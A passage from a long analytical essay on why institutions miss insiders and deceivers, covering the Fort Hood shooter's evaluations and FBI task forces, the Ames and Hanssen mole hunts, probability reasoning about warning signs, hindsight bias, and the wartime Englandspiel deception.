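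These evaluations mattered because they went with him when he moved. Bunn and Sagan, whose account follows research by the political scientist Amy Zegart, explain that the Army kept two sets of files on each officer. The local base kept the detailed file and destroyed it when the officer left. The evaluation reports survived, but they consisted mainly of yes-or-no answers and an overall rating for promotion. A new commander therefore could not see a pattern that had begun at the last posting. Misconduct by Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen also went unrecorded. According to CISAC's *U.S. National Security Faces Challenges from Insider Threats and Organizational Rigidity*, Zegart worked from declassified investigations by the military, the FBI and Congress, so her account and the senators' are not fully independent.

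Hasan held a secret clearance, and a security check in February 2008 could have filled the gap. The investigators followed the guidelines of the time but did not interview him, his co-workers or his supervisors, according to Government Executive's *Fort Hood review recommends action against several officers* (2010).

Hasan was a bad officer, but his superiors had several reasons to write him good evaluations. The Army was short of middle-ranking officers and wanted psychiatrists, and removing one was slow and laborious. Hasan was also due to move to Fort Hood, and the officer who assigned him there told a colleague at the post, "you're getting our worst." Superiors who told the truth about him would have had to deal with the paperwork and perhaps an appeal, and might have been stuck with him for longer, while most of the benefit would have gone to people they didn't know at Fort Hood. Passing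 on a bad officer with good evaluations was common enough to have a name, "packaged for export".

Bunn and Sagan add that some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look like discrimination. The evidence for this is weaker. One officer who had reported Hasan told investigators that fear of discrimination complaints had deterred others, but none of the superiors gave this as their own reason. They said they would have accepted similar remarks about other religions, that academic freedom covered the lecture, or that Hasan could help the Army understand Islam. People seldom admit to this kind of fear, so it may well have played a part, but the Army had enough other reasons to pass Hasan along that it could have done so anyway.

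Togo West, who co-chaired the Pentagon's review, told a House committee that leaders cannot protect against threats without honest evaluations (Gilmore, 2010, *Evaluations matter, Fort Hood panel says*). In August 2010, officials promised to give commanders and supervisors access to appropriate information in personnel records (Department of Defense, 2010, *DOD Releases Final Fort Hood Review*). Better access would have done little good in Hasan's case unless someone had first put the truth in his records.

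### Two task forces, each relying on the other

On 17 December 2008 Hasan sent a message through the website of Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American-born cleric in Yemen whom the FBI was investigating. He asked whether a Muslim in the US military who attacked fellow soldiers would be a martyr. The FBI obtained the message. After the shooting, the bureau's director asked William Webster, a former director, to find out what agents had done with it.

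The Webster Commission traced Hasan's first two messages through two joint terrorism task forces, FBI-led units that include officers on loan from other agencies. The San Diego task force, which was handling the al-Aulaqi case, sent the messages to the Washington task force on 7 January 2009 because Hasan worked in Washington, and left it to decide what to do. A supervisor there took nearly 50 days to assign the matter to an officer on loan from a Defense Department investigative service. The officer first read it 90 days later, on the day the work was due, and finished in four hours.

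The officer found praise in Hasan's personnel file for his research on Islam and concluded that he was writing to al-Aulaqi for the same research. The praise came from an evaluation that had helped Walter Reed to get rid of Hasan. The officer decided not to interview Hasan or his superiors, partly to avoid exposing the al-Aulaqi investigation and partly to avoid damaging Hasan's career. The commission rejected the first reason because agents often interview people under a pretext.

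The agent in San Diego thought the inquiry was "slim". He did not want to be "the heavy" with another office, so he asked a Defense Department colleague on his task force to raise the matter. The colleague recalled the Washington officer saying on the phone that his office did not interview every Muslim who visited extremist websites. The Washington officer denies that the call took place. Neither office took the disagreement to headquarters.

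Meanwhile, San Diego had collected 16 more messages between Hasan and al-Aulaqi, including two replies from the cleric. The agent and the analyst who read them had not noted Hasan's name and did not connect the new messages with the old ones. They assumed that Washington had searched the database where the messages were stored. The Washington officer did not know that the database existed and expected San Diego to send him anything new. The FBI office that received a lead was responsible for it by custom, but not by written rule.

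The agent and the analyst were also overloaded. Hasan's 18 exchanges with al-Aulaqi were among nearly 8,000 documents they reviewed in six months. When the commission searched the full text for Hasan's email address, it found only nine of the 18. The commission criticized some decisions in both offices but concluded that the reviewers' working conditions, not their conduct, were unreasonable.

### Why colleagues keep quiet

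In 2003 Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies, researchers for the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, studied why supervisors and co-workers reported so little. They found that people were willing to report behaviour obviously connected to security, such as suspicious contact with foreigners. People were reluctant to report drinking, debt or emotional trouble, which they regarded as a colleague's private business, although the rules required them to report these too. Later work at the centre lists other reasons for silence, including loyalty, fear of retaliation, and the belief that somebody else will report the problem. Many employees also do not know whom to tell or what will happen afterwards.

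Between 2002 and 2008, Sharif Mobley carried supplies and did maintenance at five American nuclear power plants: Salem-Hope Creek, Peach Bottom, Limerick, Calvert Cliffs and Three Mile Island. He could move around without an escort outside the vital areas. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission report that Bunn and Sagan cite, he called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told other union members that they were brothers in the union but should "look out" if a holy war came. None of those union members seems to have reported him, although a rule required them to. In March 2010, Yemen arrested him for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda and for shooting a guard while trying to escape.

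Supervisors can be just as reluctant. Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. From 2022 until shortly before his arrest in April 2023, he shared classified information, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with people he knew on the chat platform Discord. In September 2022 colleagues saw him taking notes on classified intelligence, and the next month his superiors ordered him to stop his "deep dives" into it. Early in 2023 someone again saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his job.

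The Air Force inspector general reported in December 2023 that people in Teixeira's unit and chain of command knew of as many as four such incidents. A few knew most of what had happened and deliberately did not report everything they knew, because they thought security officials might overreact. The inspector general judged that if any of them had come forward, officials would probably have restricted his access and shortened the leak by several months. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

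The unit had also made Teixeira's curiosity look normal. It encouraged its technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings so they would understand why their work mattered. The inspector general criticized this practice for making it harder to question whether anyone needed to know what they were reading.

People who fear an overreaction have a sensible reason to stay silent if a report is likely to end a colleague's career. They will wait until they are almost sure, and they may never be. They would probably speak sooner if they expected security officials to begin by quietly checking the computer logs.

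### How many signs get through

Suppose that a warning sign has to pass through five steps between the colleague who notices it and the person who connects it with other signs. If each step succeeds 80 percent of the time and the failures are independent, the share of signs that get all the way through is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

So two signs in three are lost, although nobody in the chain is doing especially badly. Making one step perfect raises the share of signs that get through to only 41 percent.

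One sign getting through may not be enough, because a single odd remark usually has an innocent explanation. If an insider gives four signs, there is about an 80 percent chance that at least one gets through, but only about a 40 percent chance that at least two do and can be compared.

The failures in Hasan's case were connected. Many of his classmates had seen his presentations, but their complaints went to the same few superiors, who had the same reasons for passing him on. Additional witnesses add little when they all report to one reluctant supervisor. A false record can also mislead later reviewers, as Hasan's evaluations did when they reached the FBI.

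### The 97 percent figure

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the US Secret Service studied 49 cases of computer sabotage from 1996 to 2002 in critical infrastructure, which includes banking, telecommunications and government. Supervisors or co-workers had been worried about 97 percent of the saboteurs beforehand. The researchers used investigators' files, court records and interviews with some of the people involved to answer a long list of standard questions about each case. Andrew Moore, Dawn Cappelli and Randall Trzeciak summarized the results in 2008.

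The 97 percent cannot be a share of all 49 cases, since 47 of 49 is 96 percent and 48 of 49 is 98 percent. The researchers probably left out cases where they could not tell or had found no troubling behaviour.

The larger problem is that the figure is the share of saboteurs who showed signs, not the share of people with signs who are saboteurs. The troubling behaviour included lateness, arguments with colleagues and poor work. If a tenth of honest employees behave like this and one employee in a thousand is a saboteur, only about one in a hundred employees who behave this way is a saboteur. Moore and his colleagues also found that 92 percent of the attacks followed a setback at work such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute, but many people go through such setbacks without sabotaging anything.

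The university's later research also covers only known cases. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of more than 3,000 incidents, all of which ended in a conviction or a finding of liability. The collection therefore excludes saboteurs who escaped detection, and they may well have behaved less conspicuously. If so, the share of all saboteurs who show warning signs is lower than the known cases suggest.

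### Signals, noise and hindsight

Roberta Wohlstetter, an American historian, raised a similar objection in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American officials had a great deal of evidence that Japan was about to attack. Wohlstetter used "signals" for the evidence that pointed to the real danger and "noise" for the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around it. Much of the noise pointed to other targets, such as Southeast Asia or the Soviet Union. She argued that each signal fits several explanations before a disaster and becomes clear afterward because everyone knows what it was a signal of.

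The danger people have in mind partly determines what they dismiss as noise. The Army commander in Hawaii was worried about insiders and expected sabotage by local residents of Japanese descent, so he had his aircraft parked close together where guards could watch them. This made the planes easy targets for Japanese bombers. By contrast, the Pentagon's policies for protecting the force before the Fort Hood shooting had traditionally focused on hostile external threats, the defense secretary wrote in the Department of Defense's *Final Recommendations of the Ft. Hood Follow-on Review* (2010).

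Knowing how events turned out also makes people overestimate how predictable the outcome was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff had students read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each outcome had been. Students who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 34 percent on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57 percent. The bias persisted when he asked people to answer as if they did not know the result.

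Lieberman and Collins were aware of the danger of hindsight and tried to judge officials only on the information those officials had considered at the time. Fischhoff's results suggest that such efforts are not enough. It is safer to look for what people said or did about the signs before they knew the outcome.

Teixeira's case passes this test easily. His superiors told him at the time to stop reading intelligence he did not need. Doing so was already against the rules, so reporting him did not require predicting a leak.

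Months before the Fort Hood shooting, an agent in San Diego working on the FBI's inquiry into Hasan thought that someone should at least interview him. An interview might not have stopped him, since he could have talked calmly about his research. In the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *"Ticking Time Bomb" Fort Hood Massacre Could Have Been Prevented*, Lieberman and Collins said that the government could have prevented the attack. An intelligence review panel was more cautious. It found that officials had missed opportunities that "could have increased the odds" of detecting him, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Lessons from the 2009 Fort Hood Shooting*.

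The evidence against the Army is mixed. Two officers described Hasan as a "ticking time bomb", but investigators got that phrase from interviews after the shooting, so it is weak evidence of what the officers thought beforehand. The complaints from classmates and the attempts to persuade him to resign did come before the shooting. The Army also had a reason to act even if it didn't foresee violence, because Hasan was a poor psychiatrist and honest evaluations might have ended his career on that ground alone.

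Mobley's case is the weakest. His co-workers seem to have broken a reporting rule, but he is not known to have harmed any of the plants or intended to. His remark about a holy war could have passed for a bad joke at the time, and it sounds like a warning now mainly because he was later arrested in Yemen.

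## How the CIA and the FBI missed Ames and Hanssen

In 1985 and 1986 the CIA and the FBI lost nearly all their important human sources in the Soviet Union and its intelligence services. The Soviets arrested them one after another and executed ten. These losses were a clear warning, yet the FBI did not arrest Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who had betrayed most of the sources, until February 1994. The FBI took seven more years to arrest Robert Hanssen, one of its own agents, who had betrayed some of the same people.

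Ames worked in the CIA's Soviet division, where his job included looking for signs that the KGB had discovered one of the agency's sources. In April 1985, short of money during a divorce, he left a note at the Soviet embassy in Washington offering information for $50,000. On 13 June he handed over several pounds of documents that identified more than ten sources. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994), he admitted exposing them partly to get rid of people who might learn he was a spy and tell the CIA.

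Hanssen, an FBI supervisor who had spent years in Soviet counterintelligence, wrote to the KGB anonymously that October. He soon identified the bureau's two most important Soviet sources, the KGB officers Valeriy Martynov and Sergey Motorin. Ames had already named both men, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), so Hanssen was confirming what the KGB had heard in June. Each agency now had a mole, and investigators could attribute some of the damage done by one man to the other.

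### Explanations without a mole

The CIA had an obvious suspect in Edward Lee Howard, a former employee. He had learned about several sources while training for a post in Moscow, and the agency dismissed him in 1983 after he made damaging admissions during a polygraph test. In August 1985 a KGB defector, Vitaly Yurchenko, described a former CIA employee who was working for Moscow. The agency recognized Howard from the description, but he evaded FBI surveillance in September and fled. Ames was one of three CIA officers who questioned Yurchenko, and he told the KGB everything Yurchenko said.

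Howard probably had betrayed some of the sources, so blaming him was partly right. Over the next few months the CIA learned of three more arrests, and its analysts found that Howard had not known about any of the three people. By the end of 1985 the Soviet division understood that he could not explain all the losses. In 1988 the CIA counted 16 recruited sources lost in the two years. Howard had certainly known about three of them and might have known about seven more, but he could not have known about the other six.

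Late in 1985 the CIA tested whether the KGB was reading its messages by watching for a reaction to what it sent, and saw none. William Casey, the CIA's director, then asked a senior official to review the lost cases, and the official blamed each loss on problems in that particular case. Frederick Hitz, the CIA Inspector General who investigated the affair in 1994, describes this as the theory that the cases contained "seeds of their own destruction". Most secret operations probably involve some mistake, so a reviewer who takes the files one at a time can usually find a cause for each failure. But these separate causes do not explain why so many operations failed within months of one another.

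In January 1986 the Soviet division sharply restricted who could learn about new sources. The new sources seemed to survive, and some officers later concluded that the cause of the losses was no longer a problem. But the new sources would also have survived if the cause was a mole who had lost his access. Ames had left the division for language training in October 1985 and moved to Rome in July 1986.

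Experienced officers also doubted that the KGB would have risked exposing a mole by arresting everyone he named. Their reasoning was sensible but wrong. Ames's handlers told him that they regretted the arrests but that their political leaders had felt they had little choice.

In October 1986 the CIA formed a task force of four people, two of them retired officers. They looked for common features in the lost cases but drew up no formal list of suspects and investigated nobody. Two months later Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard, confessed to having had a relationship with the KGB while posted at the US embassy in Moscow. Another guard said that Lonetree had let KGB officers into the building, and the task force spent months on the possibility that they had read the CIA's records there. The second guard withdrew his statement, Lonetree denied it, and polygraph tests supported his denial. By the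 end of August 1987 most of the task force had decided that the affair explained none of the lost cases. Ames wrote to the KGB from Rome that September, speculating that Lonetree would draw attention away from him.

The hunt then slowed. The investigators became busy setting up a new counterintelligence centre, and Hitz found that they spent most of their time on other matters between 1988 and 1990.

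### How the KGB protected Ames

The KGB encouraged several of the CIA's mistaken explanations. Its officers told others in their own service that Howard was mainly to blame. They gave false stories to CIA sources whom Ames had betrayed but the KGB had not yet arrested. One source, already under arrest, contacted someone in the United States to give the impression that he was safe. In June 1988 a KGB officer passed the CIA information about five of the lost cases, blaming each on mistakes by the source or his American handlers. CIA officers disagreed about whether he was genuine and spent much of their time for two years analysing his information.

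By late 1986, some CIA officers had begun to see a pattern in these deceptions. But the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found no sign that recognizing a ploy brought investigators closer to concluding that the KGB was hiding a mole. The ploys should have counted as evidence, because the KGB had no need to protect Howard, who was already living in the Soviet Union, or to cover up mistakes by American officers. It might have gone to this trouble for a listening device or for a source still in place. By 1988 the CIA had tested its communications and found no sign that the KGB was reading them.

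### The wealthy wife

By May 1989 the KGB had paid Ames about $1.8 million, and he did little to hide it. In Rome his colleagues gossiped about his spending, and one knew that he and his wife ran up telephone bills of $5,000 a month. The security officer there raised his spending with the senior CIA officer. But Ames had let people believe that his wife, Rosario, came from a rich Colombian family, and they seem to have accepted that as the explanation. In August 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house in Arlington, Virginia, on a salary of less than $70,000.

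When the CIA checked Rosario's background in 1984, before she married Ames and before he had any KGB money to explain, some of her friends and associates called her family prominent and wealthy. Nobody checked the family's finances in Colombia.

In November 1989 a CIA employee who knew Ames and his wife, Rosario, well reported that he was living beyond his means. She knew that Rosario's family was not wealthy and that Ames had known about the lost sources. Colin Thompson, a former colleague of Ames, identifies her in his memoir, *Aldrich Ames and Me*, as one of the few CIA guests at the couple's wedding. Her report gave the agency reason to suspect Ames and to doubt his cover story that the money came from Rosario's family.

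The report went to the only investigator working on the losses. He found no record of a mortgage on Ames's house. In January 1990 the Treasury told him of three large cash transactions, for $13,000 in 1985, $15,000 in 1986 and $22,107 in 1989. He then left for a two-month training course. Nobody took over his work, and when he came back his superiors assigned him other leads.

The same investigator had recently investigated another member of the Soviet division for about a year. That person had access to some of the lost cases and spent far more than the CIA paid, but the money turned out to come from a spouse's inheritance. When the investigator asked the security office to look into Ames in December 1990, he noted that Ames's money might also have an innocent source, such as Rosario's family or a life insurance policy on Ames's mother. The earlier case gave him some reason to take that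 possibility seriously.

The checks that followed made the story more believable. Ames had borrowed $25,000 towards his Jaguar, so the car seemed less suspicious. In July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá, working from very limited information, reported that Rosario's family was financially stable and had once donated land worth several million dollars. The committee called the effort to check the family's finances "shoddy and ineffective". Ames was surprised that nobody asked how he had paid for the house. He had a notarized letter ready that described the house as a gift from his mother-in-law, and the letter might well have satisfied anyone who asked.

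### What the polygraph examiners were not told

Ames took a routine polygraph test in May 1986, a year after he began spying. He reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had ever tried to recruit him. Ames said he was worried about being approached in Rome. The examiner repeated the questions and passed him. FBI specialists who looked at the charts in 1993, when Ames was already the leading suspect, thought nobody had ever resolved that reaction, and they saw signs of deception on other questions.

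In the autumn of 1990 the investigators decided that Ames should take another polygraph test, but they waited for the routine one due the following year because they were afraid of alerting him. Meanwhile the security office interviewed his colleagues, several of whom mentioned his money. One said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, then took it back. The security officer who assessed the interviews decided they had no implications for counterintelligence.

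The results of these interviews went to the security office on 12 April 1991, the day of the test, but the examiners did not see them. The examiners asked the standard question about money, whether Ames was concealing any financial difficulties. Ames, who had plenty of money by then, said no and showed no reaction.

Ames did react when the examiner asked whether he was concealing contacts with foreigners. After several hours the examiner stopped the test. Four days later a different examiner asked the questions again and passed him. The first examiner wrote that he did not think Ames was a spy but was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation".

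According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the investigators decided that the interviews and the polygraph together gave Ames "a clean bill of health", and that autumn they put the inquiry into him on hold. But they had kept the test routine to avoid alarming him, so nobody had asked about the house or the cash deposits, and they learned almost nothing from the result about where his money came from.

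Even a pass on a well-run test would not have justified dropping the inquiry. Suppose the investigators had put the chance that Ames was the mole at 50 percent. With the error rates in the National Research Council's hypothetical example, a pass would lower that to about 19 percent at the sensitive setting and only to about 45 percent at the strict one. A 19 percent chance would still have been far too high for someone with Ames's job at the time, which was in the counterintelligence centre and gave him access to information on American double agents.

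### From 198 names to one man's bank deposits

In April 1991 two CIA officers told the FBI that they planned to revive the hunt. The FBI proposed a joint effort, and two of its employees joined the CIA team. This time the investigators started with the people who could have betrayed the sources. By August they had listed 198 CIA employees with access to the lost cases and chosen 29 to examine closely. The members admitted that they relied more on judgment than on method in choosing them. CIA members tended to pick colleagues who had problems or gave them a bad feeling, while FBI members, who knew few of the people, mostly looked at access. Ames was on everyone's list, but some members suspected other people more.

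If there was one mole among the 198, each person had about a 0.5 percent chance of being the mole before other evidence was considered. To use invented figures, suppose that unexplained wealth is 20 times as common among moles as among honest employees, and that unreported meetings with Soviet officials are 10 times as common. Wealth alone would raise the probability that Ames was the mole to about 9 percent, and the meetings alone to about 5 percent. An investigator who considered either clue separately could reasonably conclude that Ames was probably innocent. If the clues are independent, together they raise the probability to about 50 percent.

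People in the CIA already knew about both clues. The agency had allowed Ames to have lunch with Sergey Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat, supposedly to assess Chuvakhin as a possible source. Ames stopped filing reports on these lunches in the summer of 1985. The FBI asked for the reports two or three times, then stopped asking. In Rome a subordinate searched the office database, found that Ames was not reporting all his meetings with another Soviet official, and told no senior manager. The investigator who later looked into Ames's money doesn't seem to have known about any of this.

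The new team had its own distractions. In October 1991 a CIA officer abroad passed on a report, supposedly from a KGB officer, about a mole in the agency who had been born in the Soviet Union. The team pursued this lead until officers at headquarters questioned the CIA officer and concluded that he had probably invented the report, for money or to help his career.

In the spring of 1992 the CIA told the investigator to finish the financial inquiry he had begun in 1989. Ames's banks and credit card companies reported deposits of hundreds of thousands of dollars and card charges of up to $30,000 a month. Another CIA officer on the team had been compiling a chronology of Ames's activities, including his lunches with Chuvakhin. In August this officer compared the dates and found that large cash deposits had usually come on the business day after a meeting, according to the Department of Justice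 Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997).

The timing of the deposits was much stronger evidence than the spending. The FBI eventually identified at least 14 meetings between May 1985 and July 1986, a period of roughly 300 business days. A deposit made on a random business day would have had about a 5 percent chance of falling on the day after a meeting. The chance of three such deposits all doing so was about 1 in 10,000. A rich mother-in-law could explain the money, but probably not why it was deposited the day after meetings with a Soviet diplomat.

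By October 1992 the team was fairly sure that Ames was the spy, but it did not begin briefing the FBI until January 1993. Its final report, in March, listed about 40 CIA employees with broad access and did not single him out. The FBI then opened a full investigation. In September its agents found a torn note in his rubbish about a planned meeting in Bogotá, and they arrested him in February 1994.

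The bank records had existed since 1986, and the CIA could legally request them by 1989. Hitz thought that understaffing the financial inquiry had by itself delayed the identification of Ames by at least two years.

### The FBI looks at the CIA

The FBI learned late in 1986 that Moscow had arrested Martynov and Motorin, and it set up a task force of six agents to find out why. The agents tried to list the FBI employees who had known about the two men, and found as many as 250 in the Washington field office alone. They did not check whether any of these people had unexplained money, drinking problems or contacts with Soviet officials. Instead they looked mainly for causes outside the bureau, especially at the CIA, about which they knew very little.

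In September 1987 the task force reported that it had found no evidence of a current spy in the FBI. The report did not mention that the agents had done essentially no investigation of FBI staff. A senior manager who read it could easily have believed that the agents had looked for a mole and found none.

A search could succeed even with a list of 250 people. The joint team at the CIA began with 198 people and had strong evidence against Ames a year later, although it also had the 1989 tip about his money.

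Two later FBI studies also failed to expose Hanssen. One, meant to resolve old allegations about spies in the bureau, began with the 1950s and had reached only the 1960s when the FBI abandoned it in 1989. The other examined more than 50 operations that had gone wrong since 1986 and suggested that a spy in the CIA was the more likely cause, though Hanssen had betrayed most of the important ones. The joint team's 1993 report listed CIA employees with access to the lost cases but included no comparable list for the FBI.

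After Ames's arrest, the FBI was still looking for another mole, who was said to have done even more damage. It decided early on that he worked for the CIA. But it also had information suggesting that he might be an FBI employee, and it believed he had betrayed FBI sources and operations. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that, in this search, the FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees until it received information about Hanssen in late 2000. The FBI was reluctant to suspect its own staff without a lead to a specific employee, which it was unlikely to find without looking.

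In *410*, an episode of her podcast about FBI cases, Jerri Williams (2026) interviews Wayne Barnes, a retired agent, about an undercover operation in 1998. Barnes posed as a representative of film investors to win the trust of a former Soviet intelligence operative, who was thought to know the identity of a mole in the FBI. If the story is accurate, at least some people in the bureau took the possibility of a mole there seriously. The story does not contradict the inspector general, because looking abroad for someone who knew the mole's name is different from examining the bureau's own staff.

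### What the FBI could have noticed about Hanssen

Hanssen's colleagues thought he was cold and strange, but nothing in his life suggested that he was a Soviet agent. He was a strongly anti-Communist father of six who went to Mass every day. He gave a stripper a Mercedes and jewels, but he was not known at work for lavish spending.

In August 1990 Mark Wauck, an FBI agent in Chicago and Hanssen's brother-in-law, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a dresser drawer. He reported this and other concerns to a supervisor, who dismissed them. The two men later remembered their conversation very differently, but the inspector general believed that Wauck had said enough to justify some follow-up. No rule required the supervisor to pass the concerns on, and the FBI had no central office to collect such reports.

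Hanssen gave innocent reasons for breaking the rules. In the early 1990s he broke into his colleagues' computers and read secret files on Soviet counterintelligence. He then became nervous and told his managers, claiming he had done it to expose a flaw in computer security. Some years later, FBI technicians found that he had tried to install password-breaking software on his work computer. He said he needed it to connect a colour printer. He suffered no consequences either time, and neither incident went into his personnel or security file.

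In 1993 Hanssen took an even bigger risk by approaching an officer of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, in the garage of the officer's apartment building. He told the officer that he was an FBI agent and had worked for the KGB under the name Ramon Garcia. The officer refused Hanssen's package, and the Russians protested to the US government, apparently because they thought the approach was an official provocation. The FBI investigated but did not identify Hanssen, who followed its progress on the bureau's computer system.

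In 1995 the FBI introduced a new case system, and Hanssen used it to check whether he was under suspicion. He often searched for his own name and address, and for the places where he left documents for the Russians. He also made thousands of searches for secret material he did not need for his job. The system could produce a record of these searches, which should have made the FBI suspicious, but the FBI reviewed such records only after an allegation of wrongdoing.

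### The wrongly suspected CIA officer

The FBI's main suspect was Brian Kelley, a CIA officer who had worked in counterintelligence. The inspector general does not name him, but Kelley later identified himself publicly. The inspector general considered it "understandable" that the FBI initially chose him as a suspect, given what the FBI knew at the time. A long investigation found no conclusive evidence that he was a spy, but the agents became convinced that he was.

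Part of the reason was that some of Kelley's behaviour was ambiguous. The agents also believed that an objective and scientific process had identified him as a suspect. If they had started with a hunch, they might have doubted it when they found no evidence. Because they trusted the process, they could assume that Kelley was good at hiding the evidence.

By later public accounts, a stranger working for the FBI came to Kelley's door in 1998 and offered to help him escape. Kelley reported the visit, and he is also said to have passed a polygraph test. Agents already sure of his guilt could see both as signs of a highly disciplined spy. The FBI kept pursuing him, although the CIA had relaxed its inquiry into Ames after he passed a polygraph. Neither agency seems to have decided beforehand how much weight to give a passed test.

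Senior FBI managers had serious doubts about the case but often deferred to the agents working on it. The bureau eventually sent the Justice Department a 70-page report, asking whether it could prosecute the suspect. Some of the managers expected the department to refuse for lack of evidence. Yet the FBI wrote the report as if it had no doubt that he was a mole. The report also left out important weaknesses in the case, so the prosecutors could not judge it properly.

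The investigation may even have helped lead the real mole to resume spying. Hanssen had broken off contact with the KGB in 1991. In the spring of 1999 he came across the case in the FBI's computer system, and within a day he had the suspect's name. That summer he began spying for the Russians again. He later said he had wanted to save Kelley, the CIA officer under suspicion, by warning Moscow about the investigation. But he also had heavy debts and wanted to get about $100,000, so concern for Kelley was probably not his main reason.

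### How the FBI identified Hanssen

In late 2000 the FBI received information identifying Hanssen as the mole. The inspector general's public summary does not describe it, but according to widely published accounts it was material from the KGB's file on Hanssen that the bureau had bought from a former Russian intelligence officer. The material included a tape of a 1986 telephone call and a plastic bag with fingerprints on it. Agents expected to hear Kelley on the tape, but some recognized Hanssen's voice, and the fingerprints were also Hanssen's.

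The FBI then offered Hanssen a senior post at headquarters, where it could watch him more closely. He started there in January 2001. On 12 February agents found $50,000 that the Russians had left for him at a hiding place. Six days later they arrested him after he left a package for the Russians at another. The FBI later exonerated Kelley.

The joint team at the CIA found Ames by comparing records that American institutions already held. The FBI had similar opportunities with Hanssen, but it identified him only after buying information from someone in Russia.

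### Were the early decisions reasonable?

The people who ran these investigations have a fair defence. Howard was a traitor, and Lonetree did have dealings with the KGB. The wealth of another suspect in the Soviet division had turned out to be inherited. Ames's troubles were also common. Thompson had often heard colleagues complain about money after a posting abroad, and he saw nothing odd in Ames reading old files he was allowed to read. Several CIA managers told the agency's Inspector General that other officers drank much more than Ames did.

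The CIA had good reason to begin by investigating Howard, its communications and the Moscow embassy, but its later delay is harder to defend. It had known since 1985 that Howard could not explain all the losses. By the end of August 1987, it had found no evidence that the KGB was reading its messages, and most of the task force no longer considered Lonetree a likely cause. Yet investigators did not list the employees with access to the lost cases until 1991.

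Some people objected at the time, so this criticism does not depend on hindsight. In June 1986 Casey, angry about the Howard case, complained of the clandestine service's "unwillingness to accept even as a possibility" that one of its officers might spy for Moscow. An official in the Soviet division urged his supervisors to "investigate it, not study it". In January 1987 the head of the division's counterintelligence group told managers that he knew of no remaining Soviet case producing anything worthwhile.

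Reluctance to suspect colleagues explains only part of the CIA's delay. A vague report led one of its investigators to spend more than a year examining over 90 employees of an office that had no access to the lost cases. So the agency was willing to investigate its own people, but it was slower to do so in the division that had run the lost operations, where the investigators knew many of the possible suspects. Some of the division's managers said they had not pressed for a faster hunt because they knew they were suspects themselves and did not want to seem to interfere. Hitz replied that they could have handed the task to a senior colleague who was not a suspect.

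The CIA missed Ames mainly because it failed to combine its clues and then gave too much weight to a polygraph result. Being more willing to suspect its own staff would not have been enough, because it already suspected Ames by 1990. The FBI missed Hanssen mainly because it assumed the mole worked somewhere else. It had few clues about him, largely because it never looked for them, and it never gave him a polygraph test.

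After Ames's arrest, some FBI managers proposed random polygraph tests, but the bureau's leaders refused, largely because they feared false alarms. Their concern was reasonable, and Ames had just shown that a spy could pass. Leaving Hanssen's computer searches unexamined was much harder to justify. Checking them would not have meant accusing anyone, and the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that an audit would have identified him as worth investigating.

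## When the deceiver supplies what the institution wants

Some deceivers are harder for an institution to give up than Aldrich Ames, whose work few people at the CIA would have been sorry to lose. They supply the reports or profits their institution has been hoping for, and the people who should be checking on them share the credit.

An institution that would lose far more by missing a deceiver than by acting against an innocent person should act even when the suspect is probably innocent. But for a manager who depends on the suspect's output, losing his best source this year may be as bad as a scandal that might break after he has moved on. Even if he judged the evidence honestly, he would then wait until the suspect was more likely guilty than not, which could be far too late for the institution.

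A supervisor who benefits from a deceiver's work will probably judge the evidence less accurately. People tend to accept welcome news on less evidence than unwelcome news, and good results can make whoever produced them seem trustworthy. This conflict of interest can affect a bank manager with a profitable trader as much as an intelligence officer with a productive agent, and presumably an AI company with a model to sell.

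### The captured radios

In November 1941 the Special Operations Executive (SOE), a British service for sabotage in occupied Europe, parachuted two Dutch agents, the saboteur Thijs Taconis and his radio operator Huub Lauwers, into the Netherlands. The Germans arrested Lauwers on 6 March 1942 and told him to keep transmitting. His SOE instructors had said he could do this if he left out his security check, a deliberate mistake that showed he was free. His check was a misspelling at every sixteenth letter, or a multiple of sixteen. He told the Germans it was a misspelling of "stop", and he sent their messages without the real check.

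Before his arrest Lauwers had sent 17 messages, all with the correct check, according to TracesOfWar's *England game*, an online history of the affair. MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, was receiving SOE's radio traffic at the time. Its staff noticed that the check had disappeared and told SOE. Charles Blizard, the head of SOE's Dutch section, blamed poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or atmospheric interference. He briefly postponed sending the next agent, Nol Baatsen, who landed on the night of 27 March. The Germans were waiting for him.

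After that, each capture led to others. SOE announced new agents over radios that the Germans controlled, and Dutch policemen posing as resistance men met the agents when they landed. The Germans also gained more transmitters from the operators they captured. By April 1943 they were running 18 radio channels to London, according to *Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents* (Lashmar and Staerck, 1998), a newspaper report on newly released SOE files. The Germans called the operation the Englandspiel, or England game.

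Hermann Giskes, the German military intelligence officer who wrote the messages, gave SOE the successes it wanted. In August 1942, after SOE ordered an attack on a German radio station, his side staged one with blank ammunition and reported that the attackers had fought bravely but failed. Blizard sent word that Taconis, by then a prisoner, had won a British decoration. SOE was also planning a secret army of saboteurs to help an Allied invasion. A May 1943 memo described 62 cells with some 420 men ready for action, but they did not exist. When SOE asked the army's leader to report in person in London, Giskes replied that the man was indispensable, and later that he had died in a gunfight. Giskes reported the next leader dead as well.

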